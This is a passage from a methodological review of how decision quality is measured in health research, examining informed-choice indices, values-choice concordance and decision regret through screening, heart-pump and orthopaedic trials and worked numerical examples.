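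The bowel trial also found that many people felt informed but failed the knowledge test. Among those given the government booklet, 52% gave the best possible score for feeling informed on a simplified version of the Decisional Conflict Scale, but only 19% passed the test. Among those given the decision aid, 65% gave the best score and 56% passed.

### Where the gains came from

The share of people making an informed choice can rise because more of them pass the knowledge test, or because more of those who pass act in line with their attitude. It is the product of two rates:

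informed choice = share with adequate knowledge × share of those people whose attitude and choice match.

Smith and colleagues published all eight cells for the bowel trial, so the effects of knowledge and match can be separated. With the aid, 200 of 357 people had adequate knowledge and 120 of them made a choice that matched their values, which gives 0.560 × 0.600 = 0.336. With the booklet, 32 of 172 had adequate knowledge and 20 of them made a matching choice, which gives 0.186 × 0.625 = 0.116. (Elsewhere the paper reports 121 and 21 informed choices, but the cells add up to 120 and 20.) If the match rate had been 62.5% in the aid group too, 35.0% of that group would have made an informed choice. Better knowledge therefore added about 23 percentage points, and the slightly lower match rate subtracted about one.

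Among all participants, including those who failed the knowledge test, the match between attitude and behaviour was no better with the aid than with the booklet. The two agreed for 212 of 357 people with the aid (59%) and 108 of 172 with the booklet (63%). One might have expected a better match with the aid, because it included a worksheet for clarifying values and the booklet did not.

The calculation is only approximate for the breast trial, because a few women in each group skipped some attitude questions. Among women with adequate knowledge, about 81% of those who read about overdetection had a match (99 of 122), compared with about 89% of those who did not (63 of 71), so the whole gain in informed choice again came from knowledge.

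The trials differed in what people learned. In the bowel trial, both groups understood the basic concepts, such as the possibility of a false positive, about equally well (3.57 and 3.53 out of 4), but on the numbers the aid group averaged 2.93 out of 8 and the booklet group 0.58. The pass mark was 6 out of 12, so someone who understood every concept but knew none of the numbers failed. If Smith and colleagues had tested only concepts, most of the 22-point gain would probably have disappeared. In the trial by Hersch and colleagues, by contrast, leaving out the numerical questions increased the gain in informed choice from 9 points to 31 (50% against 19%).

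In the BMJ's online responses to the bowel trial (2010), Paul Hewitson asked whether lay people need such detailed numbers. Smith's team replied that the marking scheme had accepted rough answers. Smith's team has the stronger argument, because the benefit of screening is small. A person who knows that screening prevents deaths, but not that it prevents only a few per 1,000 people screened over ten years, can hardly weigh that benefit against the inconvenience.

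Sasieni, Smith and Duffy (2015), in *Informed Decision-Making and Breast Cancer Screening*, called the breast trial's results largely "tautological", because women who have read about overdetection will naturally be better at answering questions about it. The knowledge scores in the ASCO Post's *Impact of Informed Decision-Making on Breast Cancer Screening* partly support this criticism. Women who had read the longer aid were more likely to have adequate knowledge of overdetection (55% against 27%), but they did worse on false positives (58% against 66%), and there was no real difference on deaths prevented.

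Still, any trial of teaching tests people on what one group was taught. The facts tested were also important. Only 26% of the women who had not read about overdetection knew that screening leads some women to have treatment they do not need, compared with 75% of those who had. The objection damages the index more than the trial, because whoever writes the knowledge test decides what an informed person must know. Sasieni and colleagues thought it essential for women to know that independent experts had judged screening worthwhile, which the aid did not mention. A test that included this fact could have produced different results.

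### How easily attitudes and choices match

An attitude to having a mammogram is close to an intention to have one. Mann, Kellar and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of informed-choice invitations on diabetes screening knowledge, attitude and intentions*, found a correlation of 0.64 between attitude and intention, but only 0.13 between knowledge and intention. Someone who says that screening is a good thing and then says they plan to be screened has arguably given the same answer twice. The index does not measure whether people care more about living longer or about avoiding unnecessary treatment, so it cannot show whether screening serves those aims.

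Many matches would also arise by chance. In the breast trial, 83% of the women who had not read about overdetection had a positive attitude and 87% intended to be screened. If attitude and intention had been unrelated, they would still have matched in 74% of these women (0.83 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0.13). Opinion was more divided among the women who had read about overdetection, and the match rate expected by chance was 59%. An aid that divides opinion can therefore lower the match rate simply by reducing the number of chance matches.

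The bowel aid looks slightly better after accounting for chance. The rate at which people's behaviour matched their attitudes was 9 points above chance with the aid and 5 points above chance with the booklet. This difference is too small to show that the aid brought behaviour closer to attitudes, but the raw match rates do not show that it failed to do so.

In the bowel trial, a match was harder to achieve, partly because the researchers split the attitude scale, which ran from 6 to 30, at the sample median of 27. Someone who gave the most favourable answer to two of the six items and the next most favourable to the other four scored 26, which counted as a "negative" attitude. Hewitson objected that such labels make little sense, and the participants' behaviour supports him. Of the 60 booklet recipients whose attitude counted as negative, 41 returned the test.

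Smith's team accepted that "less positive" might be a better label and tried other ways of classifying people. When a positive attitude meant scoring at least 4 out of 5 on each item, informed choice was 39% with the aid and 16% with the booklet, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 22. Raising the knowledge pass mark from 6 to 9 left a gap of 20 points. The gap was therefore similar under several classifications. This is less reassuring about the match between attitudes and choices than it seems, because the gap came from differences in knowledge.

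The order of events could also have produced some matches. Of the 341 people who returned a bowel test, 232 had already done so when the interviewer asked about their attitude. The effort of collecting a stool sample may well have made them think more highly of the test.

### People who are undecided, and choices with several options

Dividing attitudes into two groups leaves no place for people with mixed feelings. In the breast trial, 16% of women who read about overdetection were unsure whether they would be screened, compared with 7% of the others. Sasieni and colleagues found this especially worrying because the aid was meant to help women decide. But some women may have had good reason to be unsure, like the patient in equipoise who scores badly on the Decisional Conflict Scale.

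The informed-choice index can classify such a person almost at random. The Italian protocol counts attitude scores of 24 or more out of 30 as positive, and counts only "definitely will" and "likely to" as positive intentions. A woman who knows the facts but is unsure about screening therefore has no positive intention. She would be classified as having made an informed choice if her attitude score were 23, which counts as negative and so matches her intention, but not if it were 24.

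Some researchers have adjusted the index to deal with this. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women, classifies attitude scores above 14 as positive and scores below 10 as negative, with a gap between them. The Dutch version also measures whether women deliberated about the scan, which the original index does not. A woman who went along with the scan out of habit could be counted as making an informed choice under the original index if she knew the facts and liked the idea.

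The index is harder to apply to choices among several options. *Informed shared decision-making supported by decision coaches*, a German trial protocol, adapts it for women with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. These women can choose between watchful waiting, removal of the breast, and breast-conserving surgery with or without radiotherapy. A choice counts as informed if the woman has adequate knowledge and a positive attitude to the option she takes.

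Suppose a woman feels positive about both watchful waiting and breast-conserving surgery, but strongly prefers waiting because she fears an operation more than the cancer spreading. If she has surgery, the index still counts her choice as informed. Measuring her attitude to each option separately does not show how she weighs avoiding an operation against the risk of the cancer spreading, so some researchers instead ask patients to rate how much several attributes of the options matter to them.

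### When the aid changes the attitude

In both Australian trials, positive attitudes were 14 percentage points less common among people who received the fuller information. Someone who learns that a test can lead to unnecessary treatment has good reason to like it less, so this drop is not in itself a fault. But the index compares people's choices with their attitudes after reading the aid, so if an aid exaggerates the harms, attitudes and intentions can fall together and still match.

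*How information about overdetection changes breast cancer screening decisions*, an analysis of 811 women from the breast trial, found that the material on overdetection made attitudes less favourable partly by improving women's knowledge and partly through a direct effect. The direct effect might come from the material's tone or emphasis, or from something women learned that the knowledge questions did not cover. Neither the analysis nor the index can distinguish between these explanations.

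Sasieni and colleagues point out that 36% of the women who read about overdetection thought the aid was slanted against screening, while 20% thought it was slanted in favour. They also say that the aid's figure of four deaths prevented per 1,000 women is the effect of being invited to screening, and that the right figure for women who actually attend is about six. The ASCO Post, however, reports that the aid's developers had adjusted their estimates for regular attendance. The index can't settle this disagreement, because if a knowledge test takes its answers from the same estimates as the aid, women who repeat those estimates will be marked correct even if the estimates are wrong.

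### Intentions that did not last

The breast trial also casts doubt on intentions as a substitute for behaviour, because a 13-point difference in intentions between the groups was not followed by a lasting difference in screening. Hersch, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Overdetection information in a breast cancer screening decision aid*, reported that after six months 15% of the women who had read about overdetection had had a mammogram, compared with 20% of the others. By twelve months the figure was 29% in both groups. After two years it was 55.1% and 56.0% respectively, according to *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*, although the women who had read about overdetection still knew more.

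Some of the women who were unsure may have attended screening anyway. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, an Italian trial of an online aid, found a similar pattern. It scored the index on intentions, and 43.9% of women with the aid made an informed choice, compared with 36.9% of those with a standard brochure, but attendance was 84% with the aid and 83% with the brochure.

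To score the index on behaviour, researchers must decide how long to wait before checking whether people have been screened. If the breast trial had used screening at twelve months and attitudes at three weeks, at most about 46% of the women who had not read about overdetection could have acted in line with their attitudes: the 29% who had been screened, if all of them had positive attitudes, plus the 17% with negative attitudes. Yet a woman of 49 who approves of mammography and plans to start next year would count as a mismatch, even though she is not acting against her attitude. The bowel trial mostly avoided this problem because people had the kit at home, and most people who use such kits return them within a few weeks.

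### Credit for declining

Despite these faults, the index has advantages over the alternatives. It is short enough for a telephone interview, and it can use laboratory records instead of what people say they will do. It also doesn't count taking the test as a success in itself. In the bowel trial, 48 of the 120 people who made an informed choice with the aid had declined the test, compared with 2 of the 20 who made an informed choice with the booklet. Researchers who looked only at participation would have seen it fall by 16 points and concluded that the aid had failed.

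Sasieni and colleagues would partly agree with that conclusion. They argue that when a health service pays for screening because experts have found a net benefit, an aid that lowers uptake "cannot be considered a positive development". Sepucha and colleagues also list conflict with public health goals as a possible adverse effect of decision aids, since well-informed patients may forgo screening that prolongs life.

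Even if screening has a net benefit across a population, it may not be the better choice for every person in it. Of 1,000 people who take the bowel test every two years for a decade, a few avoid dying of bowel cancer and a few hundred get a false positive, which may lead to a colonoscopy. Someone who understands those numbers can reasonably decide that the test is not worth it, and the index correctly counts that decision as a success. But it would also count the refusal as a success if the aid had overstated the number of false positives by a factor of two and the person had believed it.

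## Values-choice concordance in a trial about heart pumps

The informed-choice index compares people's actions with their attitude to the option itself. Measures of values-choice concordance compare people's choices with what they want from the decision, such as a longer life or no more surgery. Researchers seldom make concordance a main outcome of a trial, but Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues (2018) did so for people considering an implanted heart pump, in *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*.

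The pump, called a left ventricular assist device, takes over part of the work of a failing heart. Patients in the trial could not have a transplant, so those who chose the pump would keep it for life. The pump can help them live longer, but it requires major surgery and makes them dependent on a machine. Complications are likely, and patients need a caregiver. The choice is therefore preference-sensitive.

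### Six hospitals and one question about values

Six American hospitals took part between 2015 and 2017. Each began with its usual patient education, which often included the manufacturers' pamphlets and videos, and switched to the new approach at a randomly assigned time. The new approach consisted of two and a half hours of training for clinicians, and a 26-minute video and an eight-page pamphlet for patients. This is called a stepped-wedge design, and it suits an intervention that retrains staff because clinicians cannot set their training aside when they treat control patients. Of the 248 patients who enrolled, 135 did so before their hospital switched and 113 afterwards.

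The trial had two main outcomes, one for each component of decision quality. Average scores on a ten-question knowledge test rose from 59.5% to 64.9% with the usual education and from 59.1% to 70.0% with the aid. A month later the two groups scored about the same (67.8% and 66.4%).

The other outcome was concordance. Allen and colleagues had concluded from earlier research with patients that one value mattered more than any other in this decision, so they asked only about that one. Patients placed themselves on a scale from 1 (do everything possible to live longer, even if it takes major surgery and a machine) to 10 (live out whatever time is left without either).

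A month after enrolling, patients answered this question and reported which treatment they had chosen. Allen and colleagues then calculated a correlation coefficient called Kendall's tau. It works by comparing patients in pairs. Take one patient who chose the pump and one who did not. If the patient who chose the pump also gave the more survival-minded answer, the pair is in order, and if the other patient did, it is out of order. Then

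τ = (pairs in order − pairs out of order) / total number of pairs,

usually with a correction for ties, which are common when there are only two treatments. A tau of 0 means that choices are unrelated to values. The closer it is to 1, the more closely choices follow values.

| | Usual education | Decision aid and training |
|---|---|---|
| Tau between values and stated choice at one month | 0.17 | 0.48 |
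| Tau between values and treatment received by six months | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Wanted the pump at one month | 92% | 61% |
| Had the pump by six months | 83% | 52% |
| Medical team ruled out the pump | 8% | 24% |

Allen and colleagues estimated an improvement in tau of 0.28 for stated choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. They found no improvement for treatment received, but the interval ran from −0.24 to 0.25, so the trial could have missed a substantial change in either direction.

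### Wanting a pump and getting one

Allen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because a patient's wishes only partly determine treatment. Doctors may decide that the patient is medically unsuitable, or the patient may not have an adequate caregiver.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 60 of 100 patients want to live as long as possible, and 56 of them want the pump. The other 40 would rather avoid surgery, and 8 of them want the pump. Tau, corrected for ties, is 0.75. The medical team then rules out a quarter of the patients who want the pump, regardless of their values. That leaves 42 recipients who want to live as long as possible and 6 who would rather avoid surgery. Tau falls to 0.54, even though no patient's values or treatment preferences have changed.

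The survey design may also have contributed, because patients reported their values and their choice together, and the statement at the survival end of the scale nearly describes the pump. Someone who has just reported wanting a pump is unlikely to place themselves at the other end. This tendency to answer consistently does not affect medical records of who had the operation.

Only 1.0% of patients with the usual education and 7.6% of those with the aid reported that they had decided against the pump. About a third of those with the aid gave an answer other than wanting the pump or deciding against it, so not all of the stated choices were real choices. Presumably some of these patients were still undecided and others already knew that they could not have the pump.

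A tau of 0.17 does not show that patients who had the usual education chose badly. Their average answer to the values question was 2.4, near the do-everything end, and all but about eight of those who responded wanted the pump. A correlation depends on variation, and most of the variation here came from a handful of people. If 90 in 100 patients leaned towards survival and 92 in 100 wanted the pump, about 84 would have chosen the treatment that fitted their answer even if the two were unrelated.

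The fall in implants is also hard to interpret. Five of the six hospitals implanted fewer pumps after the switch, and the implant rate, adjusted for hospital and time period, fell from 80% to 54%. However, the hospital with the lowest implant rate happened to spend the longest time using the aid, and the one with the highest rate spent the longest time without it. Patients who enrolled after the switch were more often outpatients (31% against 17%). They also leaned less towards survival by any means before their formal education about the pump began (3.0 against 2.2), though that difference could be due to chance. The aid probably reduced implants, but it is unclear by how much.

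At one month, 23% of surveys were missing in the group given the usual education and 30% in the group given the aid. The missing surveys were concentrated among patients without a pump, and the most common reason was that the patient had died. These patients' answers would have shown whether going without the pump suited them.

Which concordance result to use depends on what is being tested. Stated choice is the fairer test of a decision aid, which can influence what patients choose but has little control over what happens next. For judging a hospital, treatment received is fairer because patients live with the treatment they get. The groups hardly differed on the Decisional Conflict Scale after a month (15.5 and 17.9), so a trial that relied on that scale alone would have found no effect. Allen and colleagues had expected this, since getting frightened patients to face a life-threatening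 situation may make them feel more conflicted for a while.

### One job offer, several verdicts

Allen and colleagues needed only one value, but most decisions involve several, so researchers usually have to choose how to combine them. Suppose a woman is offered a job in another city. She rates how much each of four attributes matters to her from 0 to 10, then scores moving and staying on each attribute from 0 to 1.

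| Attribute | Importance weight | Score for moving | Score for staying | Weight × score, moving | Weight × score, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Family | 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Interesting work | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Low disruption | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | | 14.2 | 17.0 |

Whether her eventual choice counts as concordant depends on the method.

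| Method | Which option fits | Verdict on the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated attribute | The one that does best on the attribute she rates highest | Moving |
| Weighted sum | The one with the higher total | Staying |
| Regression model | The one that most people with similar ratings chose | Depends on other people |
| Stated preference | The one she said she preferred | Whichever she named |
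| Correlation across a group | None, since it applies only to groups | No verdict |
| Own judgement of fit | The one she says suits her | Whichever she says |

Using the top-rated attribute is the simplest method, because it needs only a ranking. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) used it with 282 Dutch people who had had a different cancer and imagined having early lung cancer. They could choose surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy. The researchers assumed that people would prefer whichever treatment did better on their top attribute. If someone ranked survival first, the researchers used that person's second-ranked attribute, because the chances of survival were about equal for both treatments.

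One group in this experiment ranked six attributes before stating a preference. Another judged 12 pairs of made-up treatments, and a computer used their answers to work out what mattered to them. A third group did no exercise until after stating a preference. The odds of a concordant preference were about half as high in the ranking group as in the pairs group (odds ratio 0.52), and lower still in the group that did no exercise beforehand (0.42). Here too, concordance improved, but the three groups felt about equally clear about their values.

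This result is weaker than it looks because Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned to measure concordance, and they describe their measure as a proxy. They also took people's values from the computer's estimates in one group and from a ranking in the other two. The exercise with pairs may have helped people choose, or it may only have measured their values better.

In the job example, income is the top attribute, so the method favours moving. It ignores that family is nearly as important to her and would suffer badly. A weighted sum takes this into account and favours staying by 17.0 to 14.2.

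### How far to trust a weighted sum

In *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014) describe a decision aid they built around the weighted sum. Users weight the attributes with sliders linked to a pie chart, so giving more weight to one attribute leaves less for the others. They then rate each option on each attribute. The program adds up the weighted ratings and preselects the option with the highest total, but users can choose a different one.

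The total can be misleading if the list of attributes is poor. Low disruption has the smallest weight in the job example, and a researcher trying to keep a questionnaire short might well leave it out. Moving would then win by 14.2 to 14.0. Splitting an attribute can have the same effect. If the questionnaire listed salary and savings separately, and the woman gave each the weight and scores she had given income, moving would win by 22.2 to 21.0, even though nothing about her or the job offer had changed.

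The scores are uncertain too. If she expected to come home most weekends and raised moving's score for family from 0.2 to 0.6, the options would tie at 17.0. Either choice would then fit her values, but a computer that compares totals could classify one as a mismatch because of a difference in the second decimal place.

A weight also means little unless the person knows how much the options differ. She may give income an 8 because money matters to her in general, before learning that the new job pays only 3% more. The weight should reflect how much that 3% matters to her. And a weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another, but someone who has promised to look after a parent may be unwilling to break that promise for any salary.

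Bansback and colleagues acknowledge that the option with the highest total may not be the best one for the patient, because the result depends on the model's assumptions and accurate inputs. They also mention the criticism that openly recommending the "optimal" option is paternalistic. They therefore applied the analysis "more covertly", putting the user's most important attributes first and preselecting an option. This seems at least as open to that criticism, since users may not notice the influence.

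Using a weighted sum in both the aid and the trial creates another problem. If the aid recommends the option with the highest total, and researchers define concordance as choosing that option, everyone who follows the recommendation counts as concordant. This may partly explain why Witteman and colleagues found that aids based on decision analysis did best on concordance.

### Matches that arise by chance

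Values and choices can match by chance, just as attitudes and intentions could in the breast-screening trial. Suppose 80% of patients hold values that favour option X, and 80% choose X for reasons unrelated to their values, perhaps because their doctors recommend it to nearly everyone. Then 64% hold values that favour X and choose it (0.8 × 0.8), and 4% hold values that favour the alternative and choose that (0.2 × 0.2). A researcher would report 68% concordance.

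Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed match rate − match rate expected by chance) / (1 − match rate expected by chance).

Here it is (0.68 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.

Chance agreement can be much higher when most people want the same thing. The review *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* describes a study in which 94.2% of participants with a digital aid made a choice consistent with their values, compared with 92.7% of those without. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement if 95% of people held values in favour of a test and 95% had it.

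Kappa can mislead in the other direction. With the same 95% figures and an observed match rate of 92%, kappa is only 0.16, although 92 in 100 people got the option that suits them. A match that happens by chance is as good for the patient as any other. Kappa is therefore better for judging whether values guided people's choices, and the raw rate is better for judging how many people got an option that suited them. A trial should report both, and the share of people who chose each option.

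A correlation like the one in the heart-pump trial is also limited because it depends only on the order of patients. Imagine ten patients whose answers to the values question run from 1 to 10. One hospital gives the pump to the three who care most about survival, and another gives it to the seven who care most. In both hospitals, every recipient cares more about survival than every patient who goes without, so tau is the same. Yet patients with scores of 4 to 7 get the pump only at the second hospital, and tau cannot show which hospital serves them better.

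### When other patients set the standard

Some researchers estimate the weights from what patients have done instead of choosing them themselves. In *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument* (2014), Sepucha, Feibelmann and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of several goals in bowel cancer screening, such as finding cancer early and avoiding a test that involves a tube in the rectum. They fitted a regression model to the answers of people aged 50 or over who had been screened, and used it to estimate each person's probability of having had a colonoscopy instead of another test. A choice counted as a match if the probability was above 0.5 and the person had had a colonoscopy, or if it was 0.5 or lower and they had had another test.

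In the online sample, 71 of 150 people matched, or 47%. But about 53 had never had any screening test, and the researchers counted all of them as mismatches. They accepted that someone could make an informed decision not to be screened, but pointed out that guidelines recommend screening at this age and that about half of these people had goals that suggested a colonoscopy. Under the informed-choice index, by contrast, declining can count as an informed choice.

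Excluding the people who had never been screened, the match rate was about 73% (71 of 97). That is still only slightly better than predicting a colonoscopy for everyone, regardless of their goals, which would have been right for 70% (68 of 97).

Some of the weights were also odd. As expected, people who cared more about knowing whether they had cancer were more likely to have had a colonoscopy, and those who cared more about avoiding the tube were less likely. But with the other goals held constant, caring more about finding cancer early was associated with a lower chance of having had a colonoscopy, and caring more about avoiding pain with a higher chance. Neither association was statistically significant, and the goals overlap, so both are probably artifacts. It would still be strange to tell someone that their choice was discordant partly because they wanted to find cancer early.

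The bigger problem is that the model treats existing practice as the norm. Suppose a hospital's surgeons push hard for an operation. Of 100 patients who very much want to avoid surgery, 80 have it anyway, as do 95 of 100 who do not mind it. A model fitted to these patients estimates the probability of surgery at 0.80 for the first group and 0.95 for the second. Both are above 0.5, so everyone who had the operation counts as a match, and the hospital scores 87.5% (175 of 200). The 20 patients who wanted to avoid surgery and did avoid it count as mismatches.

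Researchers could fit the model to patients who were well informed and under no pressure, but they would first have to identify such patients. It may be better to use regression to measure how much of the variation in people's choices is explained by their values. Sepucha and colleagues describe two trials that did this in their review of 86. In the imaginary hospital, values would explain only about 5% of the variation in who had surgery, which would at least make a reader suspicious.

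### Asking people directly

Researchers can avoid the arithmetic by asking people which option they prefer and checking whether they get it. This works well for finding failures that happen after the decision, such as a surgeon who never offers the treatment a patient prefers, but it does not show whether the preference was a good one. If an aid frightened everyone away from surgery and the hospital then gave them what they asked for, the aid could score 100%.

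Better conversations between doctors and patients do not necessarily bring care closer to what patients prefer. In *Shared Decision-Making in Colorectal Cancer Screening for Older Adults*, a secondary analysis of a randomized trial, training doctors in shared decision-making did not significantly increase the agreement between older patients' preferences and the screening approach they followed. Some patients may have had no definite preference, which *Exploring the Lack of Concordance between the Preferred and Actual Approach* (2026) identifies as one source of mismatch, along with care that goes against a patient's preference.

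Removing undecided people from the calculation can make the match rate misleading. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for patients with depression* reports a trial in which the researchers compared patients' intended treatment with their scores on two scales, one for medication and one for psychotherapy. Someone who intended to take only medication was concordant if they scored above the midpoint for medication but not for psychotherapy. The researchers excluded patients who were "not sure" what they would choose. Suppose 60 of 100 patients match, 20 do not and 20 are unsure. The match rate is then 75% (60 of 80). If an aid makes 10 of the mismatched patients realise that they are unsure, the rate rises to 86% (60 of 70), even though no more patients match than before.

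Another way is to ask patients whether their care matches their preferences. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Preference-Concordant Care Among Hospitalized People Receiving Maintenance Dialysis*, more than 40% of the patients reported that their treatment plan did not match their preferences. The researchers compare this with 22% in another study of seriously ill people in hospital, and warn that the share depends on how it is measured. Patients who mainly wanted relief from pain and discomfort were less likely to report a match. This finding is useful because it suggests which patients' wishes the hospitals were failing to meet.

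The woman with the job offer could also consider things that no questionnaire had listed. But her reason for saying that moving suited her might be that she was pleased with the new flat, or that she had already signed the contract and did not want to think about it. The item on the Decisional Conflict Scale about whether a decision shows what is important to the person has the same weakness.

Some measures go further and assess whether people got the results they wanted. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* (2025) found 67 measures of how well care matched the goals of older or seriously ill patients, and no accepted standard among them. Most (40) compared the outcome a patient wanted with how far they achieved it. This may be a sensible way to judge care over a long illness, but it is a poor way to judge a decision, because a patient who wanted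 more time, accepted a heart pump on good odds and died of a stroke would count as discordant.

### Two reviews and little agreement

Researchers have long known about these inconsistencies. Sepucha and Ozanne reviewed 49 studies in *How to define and measure concordance between patients' preferences and medical treatments* (2009) and called for standardization. Winn and colleagues updated that review in 2015 with 61 studies, in *Measuring patient-centered care*. Together the two reviews list 131 measures. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* presents their results side by side, as percentages of either studies or measures.

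| | Sepucha and Ozanne | Winn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **How researchers established preferences** | | |
| Calculated them with a model or score | 43% | 6% |
| Asked about outcomes or attributes | 32% | 70% |
| Asked directly about treatments | 25% | 24% |
| **What they compared preferences with** | | |
| Treatment or screening received | 80% | 56% |
| Treatment or screening preferred or intended | 19% | 43% |
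| **How they calculated concordance** | | |
| Match | 49% | 49% |
| Regression | 44% | 33% |
| **Whether they also looked at knowledge** | | |
| Tested knowledge | 27% | 49% |
| Assessed whether the decision was informed overall | 4% | 20% |

The shift from treatment received to treatment intended matters because, in the heart-pump trial, the aid improved concordance only for stated choices. Randomized trials use intended treatment even more often. In a third review, Munro and colleagues found that 72% of 18 decision aid trials used preferences or intentions, and only 17% used what people later did. Trials may therefore mostly report the kind of concordance that is easiest to improve.

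Few researchers combine concordance with knowledge, although decision quality requires both. When Sepucha and colleagues combined the two for bowel screening, only 21% of the online sample had both a test that matched their values and adequate knowledge. A group correlation cannot be combined with knowledge in this way, because it does not identify which patients' choices matched their values. Allen and colleagues could show that knowledge and concordance had each improved on average, but not that more patients had achieved both.

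Because the methods vary this much, a reader cannot compare a concordance rate of 70% in one trial with 60% in another. The choice made by the woman with the job offer would count as concordant or not depending on whether the researchers used her top attribute or a weighted sum. Comparisons within a trial are safer, provided that the researchers chose their method before seeing the results and used it in every group. It would help if they also published the ratings so that others could try a different calculation.

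### Good reasons for a mismatch

Even with a perfect calculation, some people's choices would not fit their answers, and many of those people would have decided well. Someone may place themselves at 1 on the heart-pump question and still decline the pump because their spouse would have to give up work to look after them. The question covers survival, surgery and machines, but not the decision's effect on other people.

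Money causes similar mismatches. A patient may prefer a treatment that their insurer will not pay for, and the woman may want the new job but be unable to afford a flat near it. Neither has misunderstood their own values. A researcher could add cost to the list of attributes, which may make the choice concordant. Alternatively, the researcher could record cost as a barrier, which leaves the mismatch in place and identifies a problem that no decision aid can solve.

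People also care about things that a researcher would not think to list. Suppose the woman moves, although the weighted sum favours staying, and later explains that she was tired of running into her former husband at the supermarket. If the list had included avoiding him, with a weight of 5 and scores of 1 for moving and 0 for staying, moving would have scored 19.2 and staying 17.0. A space for adding an attribute would have captured this reason if she had been willing to write it down.

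Some mismatches arise only because people's ratings vary from one occasion to the next. When people in the bowel-screening study rated their goals again four weeks later, their ratings were quite stable for finding cancer early (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect) but much less so for avoiding a test that has to be repeated every year (0.47). Someone whose two options score nearly the same could therefore be counted as a match the first time and a mismatch the second.

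Researchers could learn more by asking people why their choices did not match their stated values. They could then tell a patient who forgot about a side effect from one who could not find a caregiver. Some cases would still be unclear. A man who declines a heart pump to spare his wife may be acting on what he values most, or he may be giving in to a family that has made him feel like a burden. He would enter the same number on the scale and make the same choice either way, so researchers might need a long conversation with him to find out which it was.

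An aid designed to produce a perfect match could make such cases worse. If a program shows the woman that staying fits her values, she may drop a good reason for moving because the program left it out, and her choice to stay would then count as concordant.

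## Regret and later satisfaction after surgery, poster choices and coin tosses

Researchers can calculate concordance as soon as someone has chosen, but to measure regret they have to wait until the person has lived with the choice. Regret may reveal mistakes that a concordance score misses. If the woman with the job offer stays because a program calculated that staying fits her values, and then spends a year wishing she had moved, the program probably left out something important.

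### Five statements about a past decision

Most researchers use the Decision Regret Scale, which asks people to think back to one decision and rate five statements about it.

| What people rate | Answer that shows regret | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the decision was right | Disagree | The option |
| Whether they regret the choice | Agree | The option |
| Whether they would choose the same again | Disagree | The option |
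| Whether the choice did them a lot of harm | Agree | The outcome |
| Whether the decision was wise | Disagree | The option, or how they decided |

Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers reverse the answers about regret and harm, subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25 and average the results, giving a score from 0 (no regret) to 100. Someone who gives a mildly favourable answer to every statement scores 25. Several studies, including *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, count scores above 25 as high regret. By that cutoff, a patient who gives one neutral answer and four mildly favourable ones scores 30 and counts as having high regret.

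The scoring is easy to get wrong. The PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a standard protocol for health researchers, leaves out the reversal and adds up the five scores instead of averaging them. A patient with no regret would then score 200, although the scale's maximum is supposed to be 100.

*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested the scale on four groups of patients who had made different decisions. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and had more decisional conflict (0.31 to 0.52). Regret correlated more weakly with overall quality of life (about −0.26).

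A patient who took antibiotics for appendicitis and had their appendix removed eight months later could regret several things. They may regret the outcome, because the illness came back. They may regret the option, because they think surgery would have suited them better from the start. Or they may regret how they decided, because they wish they had asked more questions before agreeing.

Decision aids are meant to improve how people decide, but none of the five statements is directly about this. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* describes a version adapted for patients' relatives, in which they report whether they wish the patient had taken more time to decide. In the original scale, the statement about wisdom comes closest, but people may well call a decision unwise because it turned out badly. The statement about making the same choice again is also ambiguous,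 because people could answer it based on what they knew then or what they know now.

### Patients with bad joints and backs

If knowledge and concordance are worth having, patients with both might feel better about their treatment later. Sepucha, Atlas and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Informed, Patient-Centered Decisions Associated with Better Health Outcomes in Orthopedics*. They surveyed new patients at an academic medical centre who had arthritis of the knee or hip, a herniated disc, or a narrowed spinal canal. A week after seeing a specialist, patients took a knowledge test and reported their preferred treatment. Six months later, the researchers asked them about quality of life, satisfaction and regret.

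A decision counted as informed and patient-centred if the patient scored at least 60% on the knowledge test and then received the treatment they preferred, whether or not that was surgery. This measure combines knowledge with the simplest kind of concordance, a match between treatment and stated preference. Of 926 patients, 652 answered the first survey and 551 the second. Only 37.4% made an informed, patient-centred decision.

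Those patients did better six months later, with quality of life 0.05 points higher on a general index on which 1 is full health, and 4 to 6 points higher on questionnaires about the knee, hip or back. A conference abstract on the same cohort, *Shared Decision Making in Orthopedic Care Enhances Health Outcomes*, puts the share of such decisions at 36.0% and reports larger differences in how patients felt.

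| Six months later | Informed, patient-centred decision | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely satisfied with the improvement in symptoms | 77% | 42% |
| Very or extremely satisfied with the treatment | 71% | 35% |
| Regret | 5.2% | 15.0% |

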